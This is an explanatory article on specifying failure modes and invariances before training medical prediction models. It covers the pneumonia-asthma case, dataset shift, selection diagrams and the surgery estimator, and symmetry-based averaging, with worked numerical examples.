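# Specifying failure modes in advance and training models to respect known invariances

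## What it means to state failures and invariances before training

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer fits to examples, and developers usually judge it by how well it predicts further examples of the same sort. Some researchers argue for more than this when a model will help decide who gets a hospital bed or when a car brakes. They want developers to list, before training, the specific ways the system could go wrong (its failure modes) and the changes to the input that must not affect its output (its invariances), and then train the model to respect that list. The idea draws on older branches of engineering. Much of the early machine-learning work on it concerned medicine, and a pneumonia project from the 1990s shows the kind of mistake it should prevent.

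### The pneumonia model

The project tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that American hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones at home. One of the methods tested produced if-then rules that a person could read. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that one of these rules was that patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying from pneumonia.

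The rule looked absurd because doctors regard asthma as a serious danger in pneumonia, but it described the data correctly. Asthmatic patients usually went straight to the intensive care unit (ICU), where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. This explanation rests on the judgement of doctors, who thought the pattern was "probably" real, according to Caruana (2017), who retells the story in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. He adds that asthmatics probably also notice trouble with their breathing sooner and seek help faster. A triage tool that used the rule might have advised sending asthmatic patients home, without the hospital care that had kept them alive.

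The project's neural networks were its most accurate models. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each of the patient's features. (The AUC is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen survivor; guessing scores 0.5.) The team still chose logistic regression. Both kinds of model had learned that asthma lowers risk, but in logistic regression a person could find the asthma weight and change it. The team knew several ways to repair the asthma fault in a neural network, but they worried about faults they had not found. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive care, leading the network to rate them as low risk too.

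The worry was reasonable. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a newer readable model to the records of 14,199 patients from the project. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk of death, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The original team had not noticed the last two patterns, and Caruana and colleagues suspected they had the same cause as the asthma pattern.

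### Why held-out testing did not reveal the fault

Developers fit a model to *training data* and then score it on *test data*, which they have held back. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) reported the project's comparison of eight methods, using inpatient records from 78 hospitals split at random into 9,847 patients for training and 4,352 for testing. A random split can expose a model that has memorised its examples, but not a problem caused by something both sets have in common, which here included the hospitals, the years and the practice of rushing asthmatics to intensive care. When a model gave an asthmatic test patient a low risk, the patient usually did live, which raised the model's score, so correcting the asthma weight would, if anything, have lowered it.

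All eight models did well by this measure. Each selected the roughly 30% of patients with the best predicted survival, and fewer than 1.5% of those patients died. But these patients were all in a hospital, so Cooper and colleagues stated their assumption that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home. They wanted an evaluation with clinicians before anyone relied on this assumption.

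The assumption was false, as van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues (2024) note in *The risks of risk assessment*. It was also too general to identify a particular group of patients to check. A useful failure mode is specific enough to test for, such as "The model will rate asthmatics as safe to send home, because intensive care protected them." A doctor could plausibly have supplied that one in advance. Van Geloven and colleagues find a similar problem in QRISK3, which British general practitioners use when deciding whether to prescribe statins. Its developers ignored that some people started statins during follow-up, so a low predicted risk may partly reflect later treatment.

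Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023) prove in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model's high accuracy on historical data, even data from outside hospitals, does not guarantee that decisions made with it will help patients. In their hypothetical case, a cancer centre reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the longest expected survival. Its model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so those patients no longer receive it. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy than slow-growing ones, so these patients now die even sooner, and the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before.

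### Shifts between environments, and acting before they happen

An *environment* is a setting that produces data, such as one hospital, one season or one fleet of cars. *Dataset shift* is a difference between the distribution of a model's training data and the distribution of the data it is used on. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2019), in *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*, describe the pneumonia case in these terms. The training data came from patients whom doctors had already admitted under an existing policy, but the model would have been used on patients not yet admitted.

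The data alone often do not show what has shifted. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) open *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* with a hypothetical sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Investigators see that the input data differ and apply a standard correction, reweighting the training cases to resemble the new patients. This barely helps, because the hospitals use different monitoring equipment that gives different readings for the same patient. The right remedy is to recalibrate the measurements.

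Reweighting is a *reactive* method because it needs data from the place of deployment. A *proactive* method guards against expected shifts without such data. Subbaswamy and Saria (2018) drew this distinction in *Counterfactual Normalization* and illustrated it with a hospital that wants to screen for meningitis, which can lower blood pressure. Beta blockers also lower blood pressure. Doctors prescribe them for heart disease, and smoking raises the risk of both heart disease and meningitis. If the records don't mention smoking, a model can learn to treat a beta-blocker prescription as a sign that the patient smokes, but the link between prescriptions and smoking changes where doctors prescribe differently. A developer who knows that prescribing habits vary can act before seeing any other hospital's data. They can withhold both the prescription and the blood pressure, which the drug affects,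 but this discards a lot of information. Alternatively, they can estimate what the blood pressure would have been without the drug and give the model that estimate.

Reactive methods sometimes can't be used. Butler and colleagues mention privacy law and the cost of retraining, and often the deployment site is unknown at training time. Proactive methods require someone to specify in advance what will shift, and they can reduce accuracy. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria show that a *stable predictor* protects against *worst-case risk*, the expected error in the least favourable environment that the specification allows. A predictor is stable if its relation to the target stays the same however the parts of the process marked as liable to shift change. A model without that protection can do better in the average environment. How much stability a developer should aim for depends on how large a shift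 they fear.

It is also easy to specify the wrong invariance. The pneumonia model's predictions should be invariant to the hospital's policy towards asthmatics, not to asthma itself, which makes pneumonia more dangerous without aggressive treatment. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* makes the general point that forcing a model's output to be independent of a variable is undesirable when that variable is causally related to the outcome, as is common in health. Deleting the asthma column does not solve the problem either, according to Caruana, presumably because wheezing and chronic lung disease remain in the data and can act as proxies for asthma. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria argue that if the records had included ICU admission, a model that predicted death from pneumonia, asthma and ICU admission together would have been stable when the policy changed.

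That conclusion depends on their picture of the causes being right, and recording the treatment does not solve the problem in general. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk that has blood-pressure medication among its inputs. For one woman on the medication, the model predicts a five-year risk of 11%. Changing that entry to "no medication" lowers the predicted risk to 8%. This is not a reason for her to stop taking the pills, because people on the medication probably had a history of high blood pressure that the model does not include.

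The correct invariance for a dataset also depends on how the model will be used. Caruana points out that an insurer setting aside money for future care would want the pneumonia model unchanged, including its asthma rule, because the insurer needs to know how patients fare under the care they actually get.

### The framework from reliability engineering

In *Tutorial: Safe and Reliable Machine Learning*, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) treated anticipating failures as part of a wider scheme from reliability engineering, the discipline that tries to ensure that a product performs as intended within stated limits. The scheme has three principles: preventing failures, identifying them and monitoring reliability once the system is running, and maintaining the system by fixing what breaks.

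Under prevention they list four sources of failure.

- Inadequate or bad data. A group with few examples may get poor predictions while average accuracy stays high, or the data may not contain the answer at all, as when someone tries to infer behavioural traits from photographs of faces.
- A changed environment. Their example is a chest X-ray model that did markedly worse at other hospitals.
- Errors in the model itself. A linear formula may not suit a problem in which the features interact, and a fragile model may change its answer when someone alters an image too slightly for a person to notice.
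- Poor reporting, which lets people use a model for something its makers never intended. Saria and Subbaswamy propose that the documentation should include the shifts the developers considered.

The pneumonia case fits more than one item on this list, so the list works better as a set of prompts than as a classification. The environment would have changed, but the data were also inadequate because they covered only inpatients, and a reader could easily have mistaken the model's predictions about hospital care for predictions about care at home.

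Monitoring would have been a weak backup here. Saria and Subbaswamy describe checks that reject a prediction if the new case is far from the training examples, or if the model was inaccurate on the training examples nearest to it. An asthmatic arriving with pneumonia would probably have passed both, since the training data included similar patients and the model had predicted their survival accurately.

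Saria and Subbaswamy called maintenance largely an open area in 2019, and later work has made it look harder to tell when a model needs updating. A fall in accuracy can mean that it does, but van Amsterdam and colleagues show that a fall can also mean the model is helping patients. If doctors treat the patients it flags and the treatment works, the deaths it predicted do not occur. Joshi, Urteaga and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *AI as an intervention* that developers should work backwards from the clinical outcome they want to improve.

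### Ways of stating an invariance

*Invariance* means that a stated change to the input or the environment leaves the output unchanged. The total on a supermarket bill is invariant to the order in which the cashier scans the goods. *Equivariance* means that a change to the input changes the output in a matching, known way. The list of items on the receipt is equivariant to the scanning order, so swapping two items on the belt swaps their lines on the receipt. If *g* is the change to the input, invariance requires *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *f*(*x*), while equivariance requires *f*(*g*(*x*)) = *g*′(*f*(*x*)), where *g*′ is the matching change to the output.

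Developers have four main ways of writing such a requirement down, and each calls for a different sort of knowledge.

A *causal graph* has an arrow from each cause to its effect. A selection diagram is a causal graph with extra nodes marking the parts that may differ between environments, and Saria and Subbaswamy call it an "invariance specification". It suits requirements about policies and equipment, which can't be expressed by editing a single patient's record.

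A *symmetry* specifies a family of transformations, such as every rotation or every reordering, and how the output should respond to them. To use one, a researcher must be confident that the transformations are irrelevant or have a known effect, but doesn't need to know anything about hospitals or policies.

A *shape constraint* limits the direction in which the output may move. For example, "risk never falls as stage rises" means that if stage *s*′ is at least as high as stage *s*, and everything else about the patient is equal, then *f*(*s*′) ≥ *f*(*s*). This is looser than an invariance because the output may still change. The risk curve in the 2015 pneumonia model dipped above the age of 100, where there were very few patients. In lecture slides on pneumonia risk and age, Caruana (2022) fixes such a dip with a shape constraint that stops the curve from falling. "A history of asthma never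 lowers risk" would have been a constraint of the same type, and doctors could have approved it without a causal diagram.

*Paired inputs* specify an invariance by example. The developer supplies two versions of an input that differ only in something irrelevant and requires the same output for both. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) writes this requirement, called *counterfactual invariance*, as *f*(*X*(*z*)) = *f*(*X*(*z*′)), where *z* is the source a record came from and *X*(*z*′) is the record as it would have been had it come from another source. The second version is hard to produce because nobody ever observes it, though with images it may be easy enough. Butler and colleagues discuss photographs of skin lesions on which dermatologists have drawn marks around suspicious areas. A model can learn to detect the ink, but software can paint the marks out.

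### Ways of enforcing it

The strictest method is to build the requirement into the model's *architecture* so that the model cannot break it. For example, a model that adds up a score for each item on a list gives the same total whatever order the items are in, regardless of the training data. Leaving out an input is a crude version of this method.

Another method adds a *penalty* to the training objective, the quantity that training minimizes. For paired inputs *x* and *x*′ with correct answer *y*, the objective might be *L*(*f*(*x*), *y*) + λ(*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′))². The first term measures the prediction error, and the second penalizes differences between the two outputs. The developer chooses λ to set the weight of the penalty, and setting it to 0 removes the penalty.

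The developer can also change the *training data*, for example by adding a copy of each lesion photograph without the ink and with the same diagnosis. Penalties and added data are flexible and suit requirements that nobody knows how to build into an architecture. But they only push the model towards meeting the requirement on examples like those in training, so somebody still has to check the finished model.

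Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016), in *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, compare such restrictions to inherently safe design in engineering, which removes a hazard instead of controlling it, for example by filling an airship with a gas other than hydrogen. They accept that a restricted model may score worse on standard tests. The comparison slightly overstates what the restrictions achieve, because the airship builder already knows that hydrogen is the hazard. An invariance removes only the hazard that someone has specified, so a constraint on asthma would have left the chest-pain pattern in place.

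### What each kind of evidence can show

The central theorem of van Amsterdam and colleagues covers a model with one yes-or-no feature, in a setting where doctors previously treated everyone or no one. It proves that an accurate model can do harm under these assumptions, but it does not establish how often this happens on a ward where doctors already treat only some patients.

A controlled experiment compares training with and without a method while holding the rest fixed, so researchers can attribute a difference in results to the method. However, they often choose or construct the shift in such an experiment, and a real hospital may change in some other way. Checks on a finished model show whether that particular model has a property. For example, reading the rules in the pneumonia project revealed a problem that testing on the test set had not. Formal hazard analysis reports record the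 dangers a team listed before deployment, but even a long list can be incomplete.

Observing deployed systems shows what happened in use, though usually several causes could explain it. The pneumonia case cannot provide this kind of evidence because the project never used its neural networks on patients. The harm to asthmatics is therefore still a prediction, though a well-founded one.

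## Theory: causal graphs that mark what may change after deployment

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria (2019), in *Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift*, use a causal graph to design a tool that diagnoses lung cancer (*T*) from two inputs, whether the patient has chest pain (*C*) and whether the patient takes aspirin (*A*). Lung cancer causes chest pain, and aspirin relieves it. Smoking (*K*), which is missing from the records, raises the risk of both lung cancer and heart disease. Doctors prescribe aspirin to smokers because of the heart disease, and how readily they do so varies from hospital to hospital.

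### Mechanisms and hidden common causes

The graph has four arrows: *K* → *T*, *K* → *A*, *T* → *C* and *A* → *C*. Each variable has a *mechanism*, the process that generates it from its direct causes, and the probability of any combination of values is the product of the mechanisms:

*P*(*K*, *T*, *A*, *C*) = *P*(*K*) *P*(*T* | *K*) *P*(*A* | *K*) *P*(*C* | *T*, *A*)

A new prescribing policy replaces the factor *P*(*A* | *K*) and leaves the other three unchanged. The theory depends on the assumption that one mechanism can change without changing the others.

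Smoking is a *hidden common cause* of cancer and aspirin use. It makes the two correlated in the data, although neither causes the other. A developer who suspects a hidden common cause but can't identify it can draw a double-headed arrow between the two variables it affects.

### The selection diagram as a written specification

Pearl and Bareinboim introduced the *selection diagram* in 2011 as part of a theory of when a finding from one population holds in another. They defined it as a causal graph with extra square nodes that point to the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the two populations. A variable without such an arrow has the same mechanism in both. *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) restates this definition.

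The cancer example has one square node, *S*, whose arrow into *A* allows for any prescribing policy. By drawing no arrows from *S* to the other variables, the developer makes the stronger claims that every hospital has the same proportion of smokers, that smoking raises the risk of cancer equally everywhere, and that aspirin relieves pain equally well everywhere. A doctor can dispute each claim separately, which is a large part of why the diagram is useful as a specification.

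A predictor that uses a set of features *Z* is stable if knowing the hospital would not change its answer, that is, if *P*(*T* | *Z*) = *P*(*T* | *Z*, *S*). The developer can check this on the graph with the rules of *d-separation*, which determine whether information can pass along a path between two variables. A path through a chain (*a* → *b* → *c*) or a fork (*a* ← *b* → *c*) is open until the model conditions on the middle variable, meaning that it takes the variable's value into account. Where two arrows meet (*a* → *b* ← *c*), the path is closed until the model conditions on *b* or one of its effects.

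### Why choosing features is not enough

The path *T* ← *K* → *A* ← *S* causes trouble here. Two arrows meet at *A*, so the path opens if the model uses aspirin as a feature. At a hospital that reserves aspirin for smokers, a patient on aspirin probably smokes and so is more likely to have cancer, but at a hospital that gives aspirin to nearly everyone, taking it is only weak evidence of smoking or cancer.

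Dropping aspirin and using only chest pain does not solve the problem. Chest pain is an effect of aspirin, so conditioning on it opens the path too. The policy affects which patients still have pain.

Feature selection therefore leaves only the empty set, so the only stable predictor it can produce is *P*(*T*), which assigns every patient the same risk and is useless for diagnosis. If the mechanism that generates the target may also vary, *P*(*T*) is unstable too, and no subset of features gives a stable predictor.

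### Deriving the surgery estimator

Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria keep aspirin in the model but cut its connection to the prescribing policy. They call the result the *surgery estimator* because it removes arrows from the graph. The notation do(*A*) means that someone sets *A* from outside instead of letting its usual causes determine it. The calculation doesn't change anyone's treatment. It uses the patient's actual value of *A* but treats it as if it had been set from outside.

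Setting *A* from outside deletes every arrow into it, so the factor *P*(*A* | *K*) drops out of the product. Summing over the unrecorded smoking status gives

*P*(*T*, *C* | do(*A*)) = Σ<sub>*K*</sub> *P*(*K*) *P*(*T* | *K*) *P*(*C* | *T*, *A*) = *P*(*T*) *P*(*C* | *T*, *A*)

and so

*P*(*T* | *C*, do(*A*)) ∝ *P*(*T*) *P*(*C* | *T*, *A*).

The sign ∝ means "proportional to". To get a probability, the developer calculates the right-hand side for cancer and for no cancer, then divides each result by the sum of the two. Both factors come from one hospital's ordinary records, and neither contains the prescribing policy. The estimator uses aspirin to interpret the patient's pain, since pain that persists despite aspirin is more worrying. It does not treat aspirin as a clue that the patient smokes.

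In an invented example of the effect, a quarter of patients smoke. Lung cancer affects 28% of smokers and 4% of non-smokers, or 10% of all patients. Among patients on aspirin, 50% of those with cancer have chest pain, compared with 10% of those without.

| | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Smokers who take aspirin | 80% | 20% |
| Other patients who take aspirin | 20% | 80% |
| Actual probability of cancer, given pain and aspirin | 0.52 | 0.24 |
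| Surgery estimator, given pain and aspirin | 0.36 | 0.36 |

Out of 10,000 patients at Hospital 1, 3,500 take aspirin, and 620 of these have cancer. Chest pain affects 310 of the 620 with cancer and 288 of the 2,880 without it, so the probability of cancer for a patient who takes aspirin and has chest pain is 310/598, or 0.52. The same calculation at Hospital 2 gives 190/802, or 0.24. An ordinary model trained at Hospital 1 would predict more than twice the true risk for these patients at Hospital 2.

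The surgery estimator gives (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.36 at both hospitals. This estimate is stable but wrong at both. It would be correct at a hospital where aspirin use was unrelated to smoking.

### The algorithm and its guarantees

With more variables the formula is harder to find, so Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria give a general procedure.

1. Draw the selection diagram and redraw it with recorded variables only, replacing hidden common causes with double-headed arrows. If a square node pointed at a hidden variable, it now points at the recorded variables which that hidden variable affects.
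2. List the *mutable* variables, meaning those with an arrow from a square node.
3. Take each possible subset *Z* of the other features in turn, and ask for the probability of the target given *Z* when all the mutable variables are set from outside.
4. Pass each question to the *ID algorithm*, an existing method which either rewrites the answer in terms of ordinary probabilities that the training data can supply or reports that this is impossible.
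5. Repeat the attempt with the target also set from outside. This is necessary when the target is mutable, and it sometimes yields a formula when step 4 does not.
6. Fit each formula with any suitable model, compare them on held-out training data, and return the one with the smallest error. If there is no formula, report failure.

They prove that the procedure is *sound*, meaning that any estimator it returns is stable. This holds because setting all the mutable variables from outside deletes every arrow leaving a square node, which disconnects those nodes from the prediction. They also prove that it is *complete*, meaning that if it fails, no stable surgery estimator exists. Every stable subset of features corresponds to some surgery estimator, so the procedure succeeds wherever feature selection does and in some cases where feature selection fails. Both theorems take the diagram as given.

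### Conditioning, intervening and counterfactuals

In *A Unifying Causal Framework for Analyzing Dataset Shift-Stable Learning Algorithms* (first released in 2019 as *A Universal Hierarchy of Shift-Stable Distributions*), Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria (2022) treat surgery as one of several ways to make a predictor stable. They mark individual arrows as unstable instead of whole mechanisms, so a developer can specify that one cause's influence on a variable may change while another's stays fixed. A predictor passes their test if the target's own mechanism is stable and no open path between the predictor's features and the target contains an unstable arrow.

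The test applies, for example, to a model that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays. Both the style of the image and the chance that the patient has pneumonia depend on the hospital department. If the records omit the department, an open path runs from style to pneumonia through an unstable arrow. Recording the department and giving it to the model closes the path.

Stable distributions come in three levels, which differ in how precisely they remove an unstable arrow. Suppose a model predicts sepsis from a patient's age, blood pressure and intravenous fluids. Age affects the risk of sepsis, sepsis lowers blood pressure, and fluids raise it. Doctors give fluids to septic patients at rates that vary between hospitals, so the arrow from sepsis to fluids is unstable. Frailty, which nobody recorded, makes both sepsis and fluids more likely, and its effects are the same at every hospital.

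*Conditioning* means using an ordinary subset of the features. Here the model can use only age, because using either fluids or blood pressure opens a path through the unstable arrow. *Intervening*, as the surgery estimator does, deletes all the arrows into fluids. The model can then use blood pressure, interpreted in light of the fluids given, but it can't use fluids as evidence of frailty. A *counterfactual* removes only the unstable arrow. The model uses the amount of fluid this patient would have received without sepsis, which preserves the link to frailty.

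Greater precision requires stronger assumptions. A developer can always estimate an ordinary conditional probability from the training data, but hidden common causes may make an interventional one impossible to calculate. Counterfactuals also require assumptions about the form of the equations that link the variables, and in general no experiment can check every counterfactual claim. In the sepsis example, working out the counterfactual amount of fluid also seems to require knowing whether the patient has sepsis, which is what the model has to predict.

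Counterfactual normalization, the method that Subbaswamy and Saria proposed for the meningitis tool, avoids that obstacle by removing only the effects of recorded causes. It starts with all the features and drops each one that has an open unstable path to the target. It then tries to restore them in adjusted form. To restore blood pressure, for example, it fits an equation such as

blood pressure = *a* × meningitis + *b* × beta blocker + noise

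and subtracts *b* × beta blocker from each patient's reading. The method can also handle *selection bias*, which arises when some kinds of patient are missing from the training data, for instance because a local clinic treats people on beta blockers who do not have meningitis.

The subtraction is valid only if the effects are additive, meaning that the drug lowers blood pressure by the same amount in patients with and without meningitis. The estimate of *b* also has to be accurate. In a simulation, Subbaswamy and Saria found that when the adjusted readings were very noisy, the model did worse at the new hospital than one that ignored the shift.

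### When surgery minimises worst-case risk

A predictor can be stable without having the lowest worst-case risk. Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria prove that the surgery estimator has the lowest worst-case squared error of any continuous predictor in two situations, provided a formula exists that includes all the non-mutable features.

- The formula reduces to an ordinary conditional probability based on some subset of the features.
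- The formula's answer does not depend on the values of the mutable variables. This happens, for example, when a mutable variable affects the target only through a recorded intermediate step and also shares a hidden cause with the target. No subset of features is stable in that graph, not even the empty one.

For any hospital, each proof constructs another in which nothing influences the mutable variables. The surgery estimator is the best possible predictor there, so any other predictor's worst case is at least as bad as the surgery estimator's.

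The cancer example satisfies neither condition, because the estimator's answer depends on aspirin and is not an ordinary conditional probability. A weaker theorem still applies: the surgery estimator is the best of the predictors that a developer can learn in one environment and use unadjusted in any other. The algorithm chooses by error on held-out training data, so the estimator is best by that measure.

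Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) show in *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* that this is a poor way to choose if the goal is good worst-case performance. They ask which stable features a surgery estimator should use, assuming no hidden common causes and a target whose own mechanism never changes. Using all of them is optimal if the target has no direct arrow to any variable downstream of its mutable effects. Otherwise, including a stable feature can make worst-case performance worse.

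Suppose a disease affects 10% of patients, and hospitals have two kinds of scanner. The new one detects 90% of cases and gives a false alarm for 10% of healthy patients, while the old one's results reveal nothing about the disease. Which scanner a patient goes to may depend on whether they have the disease, in ways that vary between hospitals. The surgery estimator predicts a risk of 50% after a positive result on the new scanner, about 1% after a negative one, and 10% for anyone on the old scanner. At a hospital that uses only the new scanner, its mean squared error is 0.055, compared with 0.090 for predicting 10% for everyone. But if a hospital sends all its healthy patients to the new scanner and all its ill ones to the old, the estimator's error rises to 0.104. Predicting 10% for everyone still gives an error of 0.090 there, so someone worried only about the worst case would do better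 to ignore the scan.

*Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (Kühne, Schur and Peters, 2026) gives an example with the same arrangement of arrows and the opposite result. In scanner terms, half the patients are ill, one scanner is always right, and the other errs with a probability *p* below one half. Feature selection has to discard the scan and predict 50% for everyone, which gives a squared error of 0.25. A predictor that uses the scan result and the choice of scanner has an error of at most *p*(1 − *p*) at every hospital, or 0.09 if *p* is 0.1. The surgery formula gives this predictor. So the developer can't tell from the graph alone whether a feature is worth keeping, and also needs the numbers.

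Liu and colleagues therefore estimate the worst case directly. For each subset of stable features, they train a neural network to represent the most damaging hospital policy, which sets the mutable variables to the values that make the predictor's error as large as possible. They prove that a deterministic policy of this kind attains the true worst case. They also group subsets that must give the same predictions and test only one from each group. In a test on Alzheimer's patients, with age groups as the environments, grouping cut the number of subsets from about 33.5 million to 25,307 and the computing time from an estimated 6.4 years to 42 hours. Their method's largest squared error in the unseen age groups was 0.89, compared with 1.07 for the original surgery method.

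Kühne and colleagues also study shifts that the model itself causes. An insurer might predict claims from a car's safety features and its colour. Drivers who learn how the price depends on these can fit more safety features, which reduces claims, or choose another colour, which does not. A predictor could use only the causes of the target. The *stable blanket* adds the effects of the target that people cannot manipulate and that are not downstream of effects they can, plus the other causes of the added effects. Kühne and colleagues prove that predicting from this set is at least as accurate in every environment as predicting from the causes alone. It also has the lowest worst-case risk of any predictor if people can manipulate the remaining variables strongly enough to destroy the information in them. The scanner example, in which the choice of scanner never destroys the information in the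 scan, shows why some such condition is necessary.

### If the graph is wrong

All these guarantees depend on the diagram. According to *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026), the standard theory assumes that both places have the same variables and arrows, and that the developer knows which mechanisms differ. A developer can easily forget a square node, and the algorithm cannot detect the omission.

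Hidden causes make such mistakes more likely. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) points out that if a shared hidden cause changes, the developer has to mark every mechanism it affects. In the cancer example, hospitals probably differ in their patients' smoking rates as well as in how they prescribe. At a hospital where half the patients smoke, 16% have cancer, and the surgery formula should give 0.49 for a patient with pain who takes aspirin, but the estimator from the first hospital would still give 0.36.

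Marking more mechanisms as changeable is safer but can make predictions much less accurate. If the proportion of smokers may vary, cancer becomes a mutable variable, and the algorithm can no longer use *P*(*T*). It has to rely on *P*(*C* | *T*, *A*) alone, which amounts to treating cancer and no cancer as equally likely before looking at the symptoms. For the same patient, this gives 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1) = 0.83. This estimate is stable, but it greatly overstates the risk at both original hospitals.

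Kühne and colleagues encountered a wrong causal graph in a real physical system, a tunnel with an adjustable light source and light sensors at three positions. They wanted to predict a yes-or-no quantity derived from one sensor while an opponent manipulated others. Published information about the tunnel suggested a graph in which the sensors are unrelated once the light source's settings are known, so that only those settings are safe to use as predictors. Statistical tests on the training data contradicted this graph, perhaps because background light reaches all the sensors. In the reference environment, the predictor based on the graph had a higher error than predictors that also used the sensors at the second position. A method that compared three training environments without using a graph selected those sensors too.

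The mistake reduced accuracy here but did not make the predictor unstable. A missing square node is more dangerous, and nobody can rule one out from training data, because the change may occur only at hospitals outside that data. Even specialists get graphs wrong. In the 2019 version of their paper, Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria doubted the graph that the surgery paper had used for bike rentals. Later methods such as *I-SPEC* (2020) are designed to learn part of the graph from data, because the full graph is generally unknown.

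### If the data cannot supply the formula

The cancer example works because its graph leaves out an arrow from heart disease to chest pain. In the example, doctors prescribe aspirin for heart disease, which can itself cause chest pain. If the developer adds the arrow and the records don't mention heart disease, the derivation fails. Patients on aspirin would have more heart disease as well as more pain relief, and the data could not separate the two effects on pain. The algorithm would find no formula that uses chest pain and would fall back on *P*(*T*), which is 10% for everyone.

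Completeness is of little help in such a case, because it guarantees only that no better surgery estimator exists for this graph and these records. The practical remedy is to record heart disease, so drawing the graph before collecting the data can be worthwhile even if the algorithm then fails.

### The cost when shifts are small

A square node marks a mechanism that may change without limit. Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria defend this assumption for safety-critical uses, where failure can do serious harm and it is hard to say in advance how large a shift could be. But most hospitals may be fairly similar, in which case protecting against unlimited change reduces accuracy.

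The 2019 version of their paper quantifies the accuracy lost by using a stable predictor in linear models with normally distributed noise. A stable predictor has the same error in every environment. The best predictor for a particular environment matches the stable one when the unstable link has zero strength there. If there is only one unstable link and the best predictor uses it, that predictor's error approaches zero as the link grows stronger. The stable predictor therefore gives up the most accuracy where the unstable link is most informative. An ordinary model does better than the stable one in environments close to the training environment, but its error rises quickly as the link moves away from its training strength.

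Experiments suggest that limiting the features a model can use does reduce its accuracy. *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (2024) reports that predictors with access to all features were more accurate than predictors limited to causal features, both in the training domain and in new ones. This does not directly test the surgery estimator, which can use more than the causes of the target, but it suggests that the shifts in those datasets were too mild, or of the wrong kind, for the restriction to help.

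Subbaswamy, Chen and Saria also tried a compromise in which the developer states how likely various environments are, starts from the stable predictor, and adds unstable features back as long as they reduce the expected error. In their simulation, when the developer expected only small shifts, the resulting model's worst-case performance was as poor as the ordinary model's.

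## Theory: symmetries and input changes that should not alter the output

A selection diagram describes how data arise, but developers don't need one if they can make the irrelevant change to the input directly. For example, a program that counts the cells in a microscope image should give the same count whatever the slide's orientation, and anyone can check this by rotating the image.

### Groups and averaging

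Mathematicians describe such changes with a *group*, a set of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the combined effect of any two members applied in turn. The rotations of a square image by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° form a group, as do the 3,628,800 ways of reordering ten items.

A function *f* is invariant to a group of transformations if *f*(*gx*) = *f*(*x*) for every member *g* of the group and every input *x*, where *gx* is the transformed input. It is equivariant if *f*(*gx*) = *g* *f*(*x*), where the *g* on the right acts on the output, for instance by rotating a map of the cells.

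A developer can make any model invariant by averaging its outputs over a finite group with |*G*| members:

*f̄*(*x*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ<sub>*g*</sub> *f*(*gx*)

Rotating the input beforehand only reorders the terms in the sum. To get an equivariant model, the developer undoes each transformation on the output before averaging, so the terms are *g*<sup>−1</sup>*f*(*gx*).

*Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Equivariant Models* (Elesedy and Zaidi, 2021) proves that averaging a model's outputs over a symmetry group cannot raise its expected squared error if the symmetry is true. Suppose an image contains 10 cells and the model outputs 10, 13, 11 and 14 for its four orientations. The squared errors are 0, 9, 1 and 16, and their mean is 6.5. The averaged model outputs 12 for every orientation, so its squared error is 4. The improvement of 2.5 is the variance of the four outputs, which cannot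 be negative. The general proof splits the model into an invariant part and a part that averages to zero over the group, and shows that averaging removes exactly the error due to the second part.

The proof also assumes that every orientation is equally likely in use. If slides always arrive in the first orientation, the original model in this example is exactly right, and averaging makes it wrong by two cells. Elesedy and Zaidi consider the assumption natural in areas such as medical imaging, but it would be a poor one for passport photographs, which are nearly always upright.

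### A true and a false symmetry in one regression

A small regression example shows how a symmetry can help or hurt. The target is a weighted sum of ten independent standard Gaussian inputs, plus noise with variance 1, and there are 50 training examples. The excess error is the expected squared difference between the prediction and the noise-free answer.

*Ordinary least squares* picks the weights that fit the training examples best. With *p* weights and *n* examples, its expected excess error here is *p*/(*n* − *p* − 1), which gives 10/39, or about 0.26.

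Suppose the inputs are readings from ten identical sensors, so reordering them cannot change the answer. All ten weights must be equal, so there is only one number to estimate. The error falls to 1/48, or about 0.02. Ordinary least squares would need 491 examples to reach the same error.

The developer can get most of this gain without refitting by replacing each fitted weight with the mean of all ten. Elesedy and Zaidi's formula for the improvement is the noise variance times dim *A*/(*n* − *d* − 1), where *d* is the number of inputs and dim *A* is the number of independent ways the weights can break the symmetry. Ten weights can differ from their mean in nine independent ways, so averaging lowers the error by 9/39, to 1/39, or about 0.03.

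Suppose the sensors are not identical, so the symmetry is false, and the squared differences between the true weights and their mean add up to 0.4. A model with equal weights cannot represent these differences, so its error never falls below 0.4, however much data it is trained on. The differences also act as extra noise when the developer estimates the single weight, which brings the error at 50 examples to 0.4 + 1.4/48, or about 0.43.

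| Method, with 50 examples | Error if the true weights are equal | Error if they differ by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least squares | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| One shared weight | 0.02 | 0.43 |
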